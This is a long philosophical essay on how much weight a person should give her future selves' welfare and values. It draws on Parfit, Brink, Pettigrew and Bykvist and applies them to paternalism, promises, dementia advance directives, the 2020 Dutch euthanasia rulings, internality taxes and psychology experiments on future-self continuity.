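Parfit thought that desires based on values are different, and that a rational person must give priority to the values she accepts now. He had in mind Nagel's young man, who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man gave equal weight to all his present and future desires, he would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation favoured signing. He could give the later desires less weight because he might not change, but not because he believes the later values are contemptible. Parfit found this equal weighting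 "clearly irrational" and perhaps logically impossible. He compared values to beliefs. People can say that something is true although they once doubted it and may doubt it again, but they cannot sincerely say that it is true and that they don't now believe it.

If a person expects to grow wiser and knows which opinion she will then reach, she has in effect reached it already. She may equally expect to grow less wise (Parfit noticed that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their selected poems). Parfit saw some force in the sceptical thought that it is arrogant to trust one's present values over one's later ones, but he pointed out that it supports more than a defender of prudence wants. If the woman should defer to her 65-year-old self because that self is as likely to be right as she is, she should also defer to any number of sensible strangers.

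The argument works best against later values that seem worthless to the person now, and is much weaker against values she can respect. The 25-year-old may think that quiet evenings and a garden make a good life, though not one she wants. She can then give that life some weight without believing anything she rejects.

### The young Russian

Parfit's best example of a conflict of values is a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. Her promise raises the question of what she owes to his earlier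 and later selves.

The young man's words sound like an application of reductionism, and Parfit found them natural. He thought we may regard some events within a life as being, in certain ways, like birth or death. Brink replies that this cannot be what makes the case difficult for prudence. If the socialist ceased to exist, the landowner would be somebody else, and prudence doesn't require anyone to make sacrifices for somebody else. The young man could then give away all his land without being imprudent. Taking his speech more literally makes his case less relevant to equal concern.

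Brink also denies that reductionism supports a literal reading, for the same reasons he rejects Parfit's discount. The landowner is psychologically continuous with the socialist, and may well have helped bring about his own change of outlook. So they are one man, who has to decide how far to restrict himself for the sake of ideals he now rejects.

Two variations help show how much the case depends on psychological connectedness. In the first, a young landowner who despises the peasants suspects that books and new friends will eventually make him a socialist, so he signs a document that stops him from ever giving the land away. His psychological connections to his later self are as weak as the socialist's, and for the same reason. If weak connections gave the socialist authority over his later self, they would give the landowner just as much. Few people will think he has that authority. In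 the second, a socialist expects to forget his youth almost completely but keep his convictions. He will lose many connections, but he has no change of values to bind himself against.

Our sympathies seem to depend on one set of ideals being better than the other. But the example doesn't isolate the question about prudence, since we may side with the young socialist simply because the peasants need the land to feed themselves. Suppose instead that he admires solitude at 20 and binds himself to spend his life in a monastery, although he expects to long for company at 50. Nobody else gains or loses much, and it is far less obvious that the younger man should have his way.

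### Better, worse and equally good ideals

Brink begins his own answer by observing that people usually have some control over who they become. He thinks a radical young socialist is probably not bound to become a complacent bourgeois. The Russian might do better to keep his socialist friends and stay away from the officers' club than to hire a lawyer. If his present ideals are worth keeping, he can avoid the conflict by living in a way that preserves them.

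Some conflicts are unavoidable, and Brink says the answer in these cases depends on the merits of the two sets of ideals. In *Time, Ethics and Experience*, a review of Brink's chapter, Ilic (2015) explains that Brink calls a case "corruption" when the earlier ideals are valuable and the later ones are not, and "improvement" when the reverse is true.

| Type of conflict | Present ideals | Later ideals | What she has reason to do now |
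|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Worthless | Worthwhile | Serve the later ideals |
| Corruption | Worthwhile | Worthless | Act on the present ideals |
| Minus-Minus | Worthless | Worthless | Find a third ideal that has merit |
| Plus-Plus | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Make room for both, if possible |

If a person's ideals will improve, Brink says, she has no reason to act on her current ones, whether or not she can see this. If she can't see it even after careful reflection, it may not be subjectively rational for her to serve the later ideals, although she has objective reason to do so. If her ideals will be corrupted, she has no reason to serve the later ones, since Brink asks people to be true only to their reasonable ideals. Equal concern for the corrupted self's welfare still applies. The young Russian can refuse to protect his later self's pride in owning half a province and still keep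 enough money to heat the house.

Brink is most interested in the case where both ideals are worthwhile. An athlete may have to give up years of education and damage her health to excel while she is young, but later she will want a profession and good health. Brink thinks there is something wrong with pursuing the present ideal without reserve if that would completely frustrate the later one. He advises moderation, so as not to burn one's bridges. For the 25-year-old, this might mean asking her friends to add a clause that lets any of them leave the studio after ten years. She would give up a little security now for a good deal of freedom later. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity.

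Sometimes no such clause is available, and the person faces what Brink calls a genuine dilemma, in which she cannot achieve substantial success by both sets of ideals. He thinks neutrality then allows either modest success at both or the wholehearted pursuit of one, provided she chooses which one by a procedure that gives both an equal chance, such as tossing a coin. He admits that neither option is attractive, and says such dilemmas are rare.

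It isn't clear why she needs the coin. We toss coins between people because whoever loses gets nothing. But Brink defended prudence on the grounds that the same person receives the benefit whenever it comes. If a life of music and a life in a garden are equally worthwhile, her life as a whole contains the same amount of good either way, so she loses nothing by choosing the one she already loves. Brink could answer that this always settles ties in favour of the present self. That is true, but on his view the whole person is no worse off.

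A larger difficulty is that the scheme needs a standard of worth independent of the person's own preferences. If an ideal were worthwhile just because somebody holds it, every conflict would be a case of Plus-Plus, and the young Russian would have to compromise with his later love of rank. With an independent standard, Brink can say that the young man need not compromise. But applying that standard at 20, the man classifies the coming change as corruption, while at 50 he will see it as improvement, and the scheme gives us no way to decide which judgment is right.

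The scheme still gives the young man something to investigate, which is whether he will change his mind because he has learned something about land and peasants or because he has got used to good dinners. It also fits Parfit's view better than it first appears to. A person who asks which ideals are really worthwhile can answer only from her present beliefs, so in practice she will give those beliefs priority. She and Brink both disagree with the self-interest theory that Parfit attacked, because neither of them gives later values any weight merely because a person will come to hold them.

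### Counting distant values for less

Pettigrew thinks a person can decide without first settling which of her selves is right about value. On his approach, she gives each of her past, present and future selves a weight, and scores each option by how much those selves would value the resulting state of the world. Asking how much authority a future self has then means asking how much weight she should give it.

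Pettigrew's "Stoic objection" is meant to show that it is a mistake to give every self's values the same weight, though this seems the natural way to extend equal concern to values. Suppose a woman has only three selves, past, present and future, and two options that leave the world exactly as it is. If she keeps her values, each self gives the world a score of 6. If she trains herself to like the world better, her future self will give it a 9. The averages are 6 and 7, so equal weighting requires her to change her values, and it would likewise require a woman in a misogynist society to learn to approve of that society.

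The Stoics advised people to adapt to what they cannot change. Equal weights can require adaptation even when she could have changed the world instead. In Pettigrew's second example, she can either campaign against oppression, with modest success, or leave it alone and come to value the society that practises it. With numbers put in for his letters, the scores might be:

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average |
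|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, and keep her values | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave the oppression, and come to value it | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.3 |

Her past and present selves both prefer the campaign, but the enthusiasm of a future self who will exist only if she gives in outweighs their preferences. If the other selves' scores stay the same, this happens whenever the future self's score in the second row is above 14.

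Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with monstrous values, but he thinks the problem also arises with harmless ones. Someone who drops one harmless set of values for another because the new set would be easier to satisfy seems inauthentic or weak, and we say that such people have sold out. He therefore suggests that a self should count for less the further its values are from the person's present ones. Only differences relevant to the decision matter, so a later self's opinion of George Eliot as prime minister can be ignored, because that isn't going to happen. He also reads the young Russian's case as evidence that shared values are part of psychological connectedness, so that his proposal extends Parfit's discount from welfare to values.

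Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now prefers conservation, because it leaves her a little more freedom. But he cites research on how people's values adjust to their work, which he takes to show that police training itself makes people value conformity more. Suppose, as in the table, that all her selves give conservation 6, while her future self gives the police 18 and her other two selves give it 2. She should then join the police if her future self has more than a quarter of the total weight, and choose conservation if it has less. A third would be enough to favour the police, but with a fifth the police career scores only 5.2 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18), which is less than conservation's 6.

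Pettigrew also discusses Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should commit himself. If Fernando discounted his later self only because few memories would survive, a strong enough wish at retirement could still outweigh his present one. On Pettigrew's proposal, a more extreme wish is also more distant, so it gets less weight. He says the two effects balance out, but this depends on how fast the weight falls. If the weight halves each time the later wish doubles in strength, the wish's influence stays the same. If the weight falls by only a quarter each time, the wish's influence grows by half with each doubling, and the wish eventually outweighs his present one.

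A more serious worry is that distance has no direction. A neo-Nazi who expects to become tolerant will find that his later values are very far from his present ones, and on Pettigrew's proposal this is a reason to give them little say. Brink would call the change an improvement and tell him to prepare for it. Pettigrew could exclude the neo-Nazi's present values as impermissible, but then he too relies on a standard of worth that doesn't come from anyone's preferences. (Weights that shift as a person's values shift can also make her exploitable.)

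Defenders of equal concern have a simpler reply to the Stoic objection. They never claimed that a person's future selves should have equal authority. A woman can give full weight to the loneliness she will feel at 65 without giving a 65-year-old self who has come to accept oppression a say in whether to oppose it. The objection succeeds against anyone who infers equal authority from equal concern, and it is a good reason not to make that inference.

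### Choices that create the preferences by which we judge them

In Aneri's case, the future self who approves of the police exists only if she joins them. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, asks what prudence requires when a person's actions shape her preferences. His main example is someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. In a related case from Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Telling these people to do what they will later prefer is useless, because their later preferences depend on what they do.

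Better information might resolve a conflict between present and future desires, since someone who learns that she wouldn't like being married may stop wanting it. But Bykvist points out that this works only when a person wants something on the condition that she will still want it later, and that ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. He wants to be honest in the future, for example, even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares about honesty. A person who believes that marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she will enjoy it.

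A person can't simply go by the preferences she will actually have, because those may depend on what she chooses. If a philosopher is deciding between a life in Oxford and one in Sweden, whichever he chooses will be the better life for him by this standard. He would have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he should do, which would leave him nothing to deliberate about.

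Bykvist's solution is to ask how much the person would favour each life if she were living it, and to ignore what she would think of it while living the other. His figures for a case like the marriage one are below, if we take the first life to be the single one. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, and negative numbers mean that she dislikes it.

| | Her attitude to being single | Her attitude to being married |
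|---|---|---|
| If she is single | −2 | 0 |
| If she is married | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist compares the two figures on the diagonal, −2 and 6, and concludes that marriage is better for her. Once married, she will think the single life would have been better still (8 against 6), but she would not have enjoyed leading it. This conclusion seems right in the marriage case, but it assumes that we can compare how strongly she would favour something in two quite different lives, which Bykvist acknowledges is controversial.

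The diagonal answer is also open to the Stoic objection. Aneri would give her life an 18 as a police officer and a 6 as a conservation officer, so on this answer the police career is much better for her. The same calculation favours learning to love an oppressive society. Bykvist has some protection, because he assumes that we have already set aside irrational or inauthentic preferences, and he allows for theories on which only worthwhile lives count. But these restrictions, again, don't come from the preferences themselves.

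Pettigrew gives an example that shows why later approval can be a poor guide. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait. Expecting to be glad later is a respectable reason for going on an evening run, but a terrible reason for Deborah to conceive now. Her gladness would come from her attachment to the child, so it would not be evidence about whether she had chosen well.

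Bykvist asks what is best for a person, but a future self's authority involves more than that. Aneri could accept that she would be better off in the police and still decline to join, because she doesn't want to become someone who values conformity.

### Attitudes to other times in one's life

Bykvist's 2007 paper assumes, for simplicity, that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life. He later extended the diagonal answer to changes within a life, and Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against the extension. Moreno puts numbers on Nagel's example of someone who prefers adventure when young and quiet when old, and who gets each at the right time:

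| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self's attitude | 10 | −5 |
| Old self's attitude | −3 | 7 |

On the diagonal answer, only each self's attitude to its own period counts, so youth scores 10 and old age 7. Moreno thinks two other sums are worth doing. Adding along each row shows how well things go judged by that self's attitudes, which is roughly how well *off* the person is at that time. The young self scores 5 and the old self 4. Adding down each column shows how good that period is judged by all her attitudes to it, which is roughly how good it is *for* her. Youth scores 7 and old age 2. Both methods give a total of 9 for the whole life.

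Bykvist objects to the column method with a case in which the young self dislikes both periods (−2 and −4) and the old self likes both (2 and 4). Each column adds up to zero, yet the life has surely improved. Moreno answers that it has improved in one sense. The rows add up to −6 for the young self and 6 for the old self, so the person is much better off when old, although neither period is a better thing to have in her life than the other.

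For the question of authority, the most useful part of Moreno's argument is its explanation of why the diagonal answer seems so natural. When a young man says he dislikes the quiet life, he usually means that he would dislike living it now. He doesn't mind that he will live quietly at 70, so his two selves don't disagree, and each can decide how to spend its own years. But sometimes a person cares now about how things will be later. Moreno argues that it is then arbitrary to ignore that attitude, since it is one of her present concerns and events will either satisfy it or not.

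The 25-year-old has attitudes of both kinds. A garden would bore her today, but she doesn't mind the 65-year-old having one, so her boredom gives her no reason to interfere. But she may want the studio to be there for young bands in forty years, whoever she has become by then. That wish would be about the later time, so it would conflict directly with the 65-year-old's wish to sell. Moreno's distinction helps us identify this conflict but not settle it. Moreno says that how far each attitude should count in a decision probably depends on more than how we measure well-being, including how much a person identifies with the values she holds at other times.

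## Acting for or against another person's later self

Parents, spouses, doctors and governments sometimes have to decide whether to protect a person from her own choices or hold her to them. Parfit's defence of discounting doesn't settle what they should do. A 25-year-old may care less about herself at 65 because she is only weakly connected to that later self. A government isn't psychologically connected to her at either age, so her reason for caring less isn't automatically a reason for the government to do the same.

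### Imprudence as a moral wrong

Parfit wanted to be able to criticise the boy who starts to smoke even if the boy does not discount his future steeply enough to be irrational. In his 1982 talk, he suggested that morality should "annex" the territory that prudence had abandoned. Traditional morality includes a few duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents, but no general duty to avoid bringing greater burdens on oneself later. Parfit thought this was partly because people already considered such behaviour irrational and so had never needed such a duty.

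In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit offered two ways to fill the gap. The first is the impartial argument that an act that causes more suffering than it prevents makes the outcome worse, and that this is not excused when the person who acts is the one who will suffer. The second appeals to special obligations, like those people have to their children, pupils or patients. Parfit compared future selves to future generations, who do not exist yet and so cannot vote or defend themselves. Since the boy does not identify with the man he will become, we can more easily see him as exposing someone else to the risk of a painful death.

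The impartial argument implies that smoking is wrong, but also that it is wrong, if only slightly, for the 25-year-old to ever pick a smaller pleasure now over a larger one later. Special obligations, by contrast, could be limited to serious harm. That is closer to Parfit's view, since he claimed only that *great* imprudence is wrong.

The philosophers who discussed Parfit's talk did not all accept his proposal. Dennett (1982), in *Summary of discussion*, suggested that imprudence is immoral to the extent that it burdens society later, which would excuse a smoker who pays for his own care and has no dependants. Parfit replied that adding to the sum of suffering is open to moral criticism even when nobody else is affected. Richard Rorty questioned whether we have to call imprudence either irrational or immoral. Harry Frankfurt and Alasdair MacIntyre proposed other models, based on values that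 govern a person's relation to himself and on special duties like those of parents. Rorty's doubt was reasonable, because we can also criticize imprudence as reckless or wasteful. But the choice matters if others are going to intervene, since wrongdoing gives them a justification that mere waste does not.

Bernard Williams, reviewing Parfit's book in 1984, objected that if imprudence is immorality, "then suicide is murder". He also asked why a metaphysical theory should change how people with a strong sense of their own identity feel or act. Parfit could reply that the smoker's later self will exist and suffer, whereas suicide leaves no later self to be a victim. But this reply has the awkward implication that people wrong a later self by causing it a painful old age, but wrong no later self by dying before a happy one.

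*Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (Viganò 2023) defends a duty of prudence that does not depend on adding up suffering. A present self has more power than a future one only because it comes first, and Viganò thinks this does not entitle it to stop the future self from living by its own principles. The present self must therefore protect health, education, income and other things a person would need whatever her principles. A young athlete may specialise, but she should also get an education that would let her do something else. Viganò calls the future self's claim a "right to an open present". Suicide infringes this right, though ending the pain of a terminal illness may outweigh the right.

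Viganò adapted the idea from Joel Feinberg, who argued that children have a right to an open future. Feinberg refused to extend the right to adults, because he thought an adult's present autonomy takes precedence even over his probable future good.

### How this changes the case for paternalism

Parfit ended the 1982 talk by asking whether calling imprudence immoral strengthens or weakens the case for coercion. By 1984 he thought it strengthened the case. Someone acting irrationally can say that this is his own affair, and most people agree that they have no general right to stop him. But they also think that they may stop serious wrongdoing. If great imprudence is seriously wrong, Parfit argued, autonomy does not protect it. He acknowledged the familiar objections that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that it is harder for others to know whether something is a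 mistake.

Parfit's example of the smoking boy makes this conclusion seem easier to accept than it is, because hardly anyone objects to stopping children from smoking. His argument applies equally to a man of 40 who has read all the warnings. Parfit also moves quickly from the claim that an act is seriously wrong to the claim that other people are entitled to prevent it by force. Betraying a friend can be seriously wrong, but few people would want the police to stop it. The argument is most plausible for wrongs that physically injure someone who has not agreed to the risk. The two sides disagree about whether the smoker's consent at 40 counts as consent for himself at 65, and so about whether his later self has agreed.

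Treating later selves like other people can also count against paternalism. Parfit imagined that we could impose some hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit in adult life or for a similar benefit to a younger brother. Most people think the hardship cannot be unfair if the same child later benefits. Parfit thought this becomes less clear if the child is only weakly connected to the adult they become, because the adult's benefit may not fully compensate the child. On this view, parents who make their daughter practise the violin for five hours a day need a better justification than the career she may have at thirty.

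Most people think the duty not to injure others is stricter than the duty to benefit them. If a later self is like another person, the case for stopping a 25-year-old from ruining his lungs by smoking is stronger than the case for making him save for a pension.

### A promise to an earlier self

In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist has his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift of his land. By middle age he has lost his socialist ideals, and he tells her that he releases her from the promise.

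Normally the Russian could waive the promise made to him. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always waive a promise he has received, even if he earlier asked that no waiver be accepted. Parfit compared this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when a person's judgement is impaired. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can refuse when he begs for them, just as Odysseus's crew could ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. These exceptions don't apply to the Russian, because his judgement is not impaired in middle age.

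Parfit thought that the man's wife could still regard herself as bound if she believed she had made the promise to the young man she married, and that her husband is now only that man's later self. Her promise would then be like one made to someone who has died and can no longer release her from it. Parfit noted that people can avoid this difficulty by promising to help someone "and all of your later selves". It is less clear that a person can bind his own later selves by promising on their behalf.

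A promise to someone who has died usually involves no one like this husband, who is alive, has a stake in the land and is asking his wife to change course. On Viganò's theory, a future self whose core principles have changed is a distinct self and may abandon an earlier self's plans, so the husband has a right not to be governed by the young socialist. But if he is distinct from the socialist, he did not receive the promise and cannot waive it. His wife would then owe it to the socialist to keep her promise, even though her husband has a right not to be bound by the socialist's plans.

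A simpler account is that she made a promise to one man, who has now released her. She may still have good reasons to refuse him, since the peasants need the land and she may share the ideals he has lost. These reasons explain most of the example's appeal, and they do not require her to decide when one self ended and another began. Parfit admitted that no fixed criterion could settle that question.

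### Advance directives and dementia

Doctors and relatives face a harder version of the wife's problem when someone develops dementia. An advance directive sets out how a person wants others to treat her if she can no longer make decisions. Agnieszka Jaworska's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the orthodox legal view that whoever decides for a formerly competent patient should follow her directive if she left one. If she didn't, they should work out what she would have chosen, and if they can't, they should consider her best interests in general. This works well for someone who is permanently unconscious, because she has no new wishes that could conflict with her old ones.

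Dementia can bring a person's earlier wishes into conflict with her later interests. Suppose a woman who takes great pride in her intellect writes that nobody should prolong her life if she becomes demented. Years later, she has dementia and no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys music and her garden. She then gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he pointed out that we can consider such a patient as she is now, or as someone whose dementia is the last stage of a whole life. What is best for her now may not make her life better overall. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished *experiential interests*, or interests in how life feels, from *critical interests*, or interests in getting what one values. Bae, in *Interpreting and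 Improving Advance Directives*, gives casual golf as an example of an experiential interest, since people who don't enjoy golf are not missing anything they ought to want.

A person's experiential interest in something lapses when she can no longer enjoy it. There is no point in giving an adult the dolls she loved at six. But critical interests can outlast the person's awareness of them. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, others can look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought that the woman's interest in avoiding the indignity of dementia remains hers in the same way. He also argued that respecting a competent person's autonomy includes respecting her decisions about later dementia, "even if they contradict the desires" she has by then (quoted in *Precedent Autonomy*, 1999).

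This view has to explain why people are not always bound by what they used to value. Parfit's man who spent fifty years trying to save Venice can surely stop when he loses interest. Dworkin can say that the man is able to form new critical interests, while a patient who has lost the capacity for autonomy is not, so her old ones still apply. The case for following her directive therefore depends both on her having lost that capacity and on her being the same person who signed it.

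Rebecca Dresser challenged the second condition in 1986. If identity consists in psychological continuity, severe dementia may destroy it, and the directive would then be one person's instructions for treating another. *Descendants and Advance Directives* credits Dresser with the first version of this objection, which Allen Buchanan called "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia "the someone-else problem". Dresser also argued that even if the patient is the same person, decisions can affect only her present and future, so serving interests she no longer has is pointless. Dworkin's sailor example is a good reply only to this second argument.

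A reductionist need not agree that dementia turns someone into a different person. Psychological continuity requires only strong links from each day to the next, so a slow decline could preserve it for years. Late in the disease, there may be too few connections of any kind to meet Parfit's standard. But Parfit described this as a person gradually ceasing to exist, and it is doubtful that a new person would replace the old one.

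Buchanan's reply to Dresser uses this point. The slavery argument works only if the patient is no longer the same person but is still a person. Buchanan argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person. If only such extreme losses break identity, there is no new person whose rights the directive could violate. Buchanan and Dan Brock later proposed that the earlier person has "something like a property right" over what happens to her successor, much as people have a say over what happens to their corpses.

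This removes the charge of slavery but leaves a serious problem. If the patient is conscious, she can enjoy music, as a corpse can't, and her pleasures and pains matter whether or not she counts as a person. Even owning an animal doesn't entitle someone to treat it however they like. Buchanan and Brock need to show that the earlier person's right outweighs the patient's interests, and the comparison with corpses doesn't show this.

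In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska challenges Dworkin's other condition, that the patient has lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that people with dementia can still have critical interests. Dworkin's notion of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often destroys the ability to act on values before the ability to hold them. A patient may firmly believe that family ties or helping others are important, but be too confused to work out what to do about them. Jaworska thinks a person's present interests get their authority from the ability to value. Caregivers can do the planning that the patient can't.

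This seems right for many people in the middle stages of the disease. If the woman with pneumonia still values her daughter's visits, she has a critical interest in living, and it is hard to see why an older interest should automatically override it. Seana Shiffrin goes further and would protect a patient's choices as long as the patient has a will to exercise. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that patients keep some right to make present choices because doing so gives them a "sense of liberty". Dworkin's defenders can reply that values deserve more respect than passing preferences, but they then have to find out which of these a confused patient is expressing.

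None of these positions follows from the degree of remaining psychological connectedness alone. McMahan thinks prudential concern should weaken as the connections do, but he still sides with the earlier self when the later one is no longer a person, because the earlier self was rational and her interests belong to the longer, more unified part of the life. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* objects that weaker connections should also weaken the directive's authority. Jaworska adds that the size of the interests matters. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake now.

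### The Dutch rulings of 2020

In the Netherlands, the question reached the courts after a geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease in 2016. Dutch law allows doctors to perform euthanasia if they meet certain requirements, and accepts a written request in place of a spoken one when a patient can no longer express her will.

*Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) reports that the woman was determined to avoid the fate of her mother, who had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. In her first directive, she asked for euthanasia at a time when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home. About a year before her death, she amended it to say that she wanted euthanasia "when I consider the time right". At home she often said that she wanted to die, but not now. In the nursing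 home, when the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things weren't bad enough yet.

The geriatrician relied on the written directive. She secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee, and when the woman woke during the procedure and tried to sit up, her family held her down. The geriatrician later said she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said she did not want euthanasia.

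The bodies that judged the case disagreed about the directive and about the woman's later words:

| Body | Decision |
|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The request was unclear, and the doctor should have stopped when the patient resisted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand; patients with dementia can still refuse euthanasia |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning |
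| District Court of The Hague | Acquittal; the doctor did not have to check the patient's current wishes |
| Supreme Court, criminal ruling | Upheld the District Court's judgment |
| Supreme Court, disciplinary ruling | Overturned the central board's decision |

The Supreme Court gave both rulings on 21 April 2020. The criminal appeal was meant to clarify the law and could not affect the doctor's acquittal (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*). The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request in advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation. The doctor may consider the patient's circumstances as well as the wording when interpreting the request, and has reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one.

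The court gave the patient's later behaviour a limited role. A doctor must not proceed if what the patient says or does shows that her condition is not the one she described in her request. But, in Buijsen's account of the ruling, words spoken after she can no longer form a will on the matter do not automatically withdraw the request. They are evidence about whether the conditions she set in it have been met. The regional disciplinary board had come much closer to giving her a veto at that stage.

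The ruling appears to support Dworkin only in part. Dutch law also requires that the patient be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The woman who enjoys music and her garden would not qualify for euthanasia, however clearly she had asked for it, because her later welfare can block the request even when her later wishes cannot. Withholding her antibiotics would raise different legal questions. The court also assumed that the patient is the same person who wrote the request, so the ruling does not address Dresser's objection.

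Buijsen thinks both rulings are badly flawed. The statute applies when patients can no longer express their will, which, read literally, covers only those in a deep coma. The court relied on parliamentary papers from about twenty years earlier to support a broader reading, and never mentioned the human-rights treaties that protect vulnerable people's lives as well as their choices. Such cases are rare. Only 14 of the 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia that doctors reported from 2012 to 2019 relied on a written directive.

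### Taxing harm to later selves

Governments can also protect later selves through prices. Economists call the harm that a polluting factory does to people downstream an externality, and a tax of the right size makes the factory take that harm into account. An *internality* is harm that a person does to his later self and does not fully take into account when he chooses. If smokers ignore part of the harm to themselves, a tax on cigarettes can make up for the part they ignore.

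The size of the tax depends on how much weight the later harm should have. Suppose that a man of 25 pays $10 for a pack of cigarettes that gives him $16 worth of enjoyment and will cause him $20 worth of harm at 65. (The figures stand for amounts of welfare, so we can ignore interest.) If he gives the harm only 24 per cent of its full weight, in line with the toy model of connectedness, it counts for $4.80 and he buys the pack. The tax needed to correct his choice is the difference between $4.80 and whatever the government thinks he should have counted:

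| Weight the government gives to harm at 65 | Harm it counts | Tax per pack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $20.00 | $15.20 |
| 66 per cent | $13.20 | $8.40 |
| 24 per cent | $4.80 | None |

The case for the full tax therefore assumes that the smoker should care as much about his later self as his present one. If Parfit is right, the lower weight he gives his later suffering may not be a mistake, and the government cannot justify the whole $15.20 as correcting an error in his reasoning. It could still appeal to impartial morality and count his suffering at 65 as it would count a stranger's, but it should then say that it is protecting the later self from the earlier one.

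Behavioural economists usually rely instead on the idea that people act against their own considered preferences. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, describe the common practice of dividing a person into a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer", and giving authority to the planner. This makes sense for a smoker who resolves every evening to quit and smokes every morning. His psychological connections barely change overnight, so they don't explain the reversal, and a tax may help him keep his resolution. But this reasoning justifies only the part of the tax that corrects his impulsiveness. If he still gives his health at 65 a weight of 24 per cent when he thinks calmly, that discount is part of his planner's preferences, and the reasoning doesn't justify taxing him to correct it.

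Critics also ask why the planner should have authority. Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of policies that steer people's choices, concedes that people may have some of the best experiences of their lives when they act as doers, even if they regret it later. Robert Sugden thinks economists should support arrangements that let people pursue what they want, however inconsistent their preferences are over time. Douglas Bernheim objects that terms such as "present bias" and "self-control problems" already contain a judgement about what is good for people.

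Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider every simple rule for choosing between a person's selves arbitrary, whether it follows the present preference, the earliest one or that of the majority. Most of a person's selves might be short-sighted, for example. They suggest that economists should first establish what makes someone the same person over time. This is unlikely to settle the dispute over the tax, because Parfit and Brink agree that the smoker will be the same person at 65 but disagree about how much he must care about himself at that age.

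The critics are most convincing when a later self merely has different tastes. Lung cancer is bad for the smoker at 65 whatever he values by then, so the dispute is only about how much weight his later suffering should have when he is 25. Even a government that gave it a weight of 66 per cent would charge him more than half of the full tax.

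## Experiments on felt connection to a later self

The smoker who gives his health at 65 only 24 per cent of its full weight is imaginary, so his example doesn't show that real people discount in this way. Because psychologists can't count how many of a person's memories and intentions will survive into old age, they ask people how connected they feel to their future self, or how similar they expect to be, and compare the answers with how willing they are to wait for money and other benefits.

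### Similarity and saving

Shane Frederick ran the first direct test in 1999. He asked people how similar they were to their future selves at various times, such as 5, 10 or 20 years ahead, and how much money at each of those times would be worth as much to them as $100 tomorrow. For most delays, the two answers were almost uncorrelated. People who expected to change a great deal over 20 years were about as patient over that period as people who expected to stay the same.

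In 2009, Hal Ersner-Hershfield (who now publishes as Hershfield) and his colleagues got a more positive result with a simpler measure. They asked people to choose from pairs of circles, ranging from no overlap to almost complete overlap, the pair that best showed how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. At least a week later, 65 of the Stanford students who did this made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Those who picked more overlap chose the larger sum more often, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among 40 other people, who received part of one of their choices in real money, the correlation was 0.30.

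The team also surveyed 155 adults around San Francisco. Those who felt more similar to their later selves had more assets, with a correlation of 0.34, or 0.23 after controlling for age. Feeling similar had no significant relation to debt. Hershfield (2011) adds in a review, *Future self-continuity*, that the link with assets remains after controlling for education. But wealth could also make people feel more similar to their later selves, since someone with a paid-off house may expect the next ten years to be much like the last ten.

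These results support Parfit's discount less than they seem to. The students had to wait only 10 to 75 days for the larger sums, and hardly any psychological connections fade in that time. The researchers also asked the students how much they cared about the person they would be in ten years, and the answers did not reliably predict patience. Hershfield explains that nearly everyone gave a high rating, which left little variation. If so, many people who feel unlike their later selves may still care about them a great deal.

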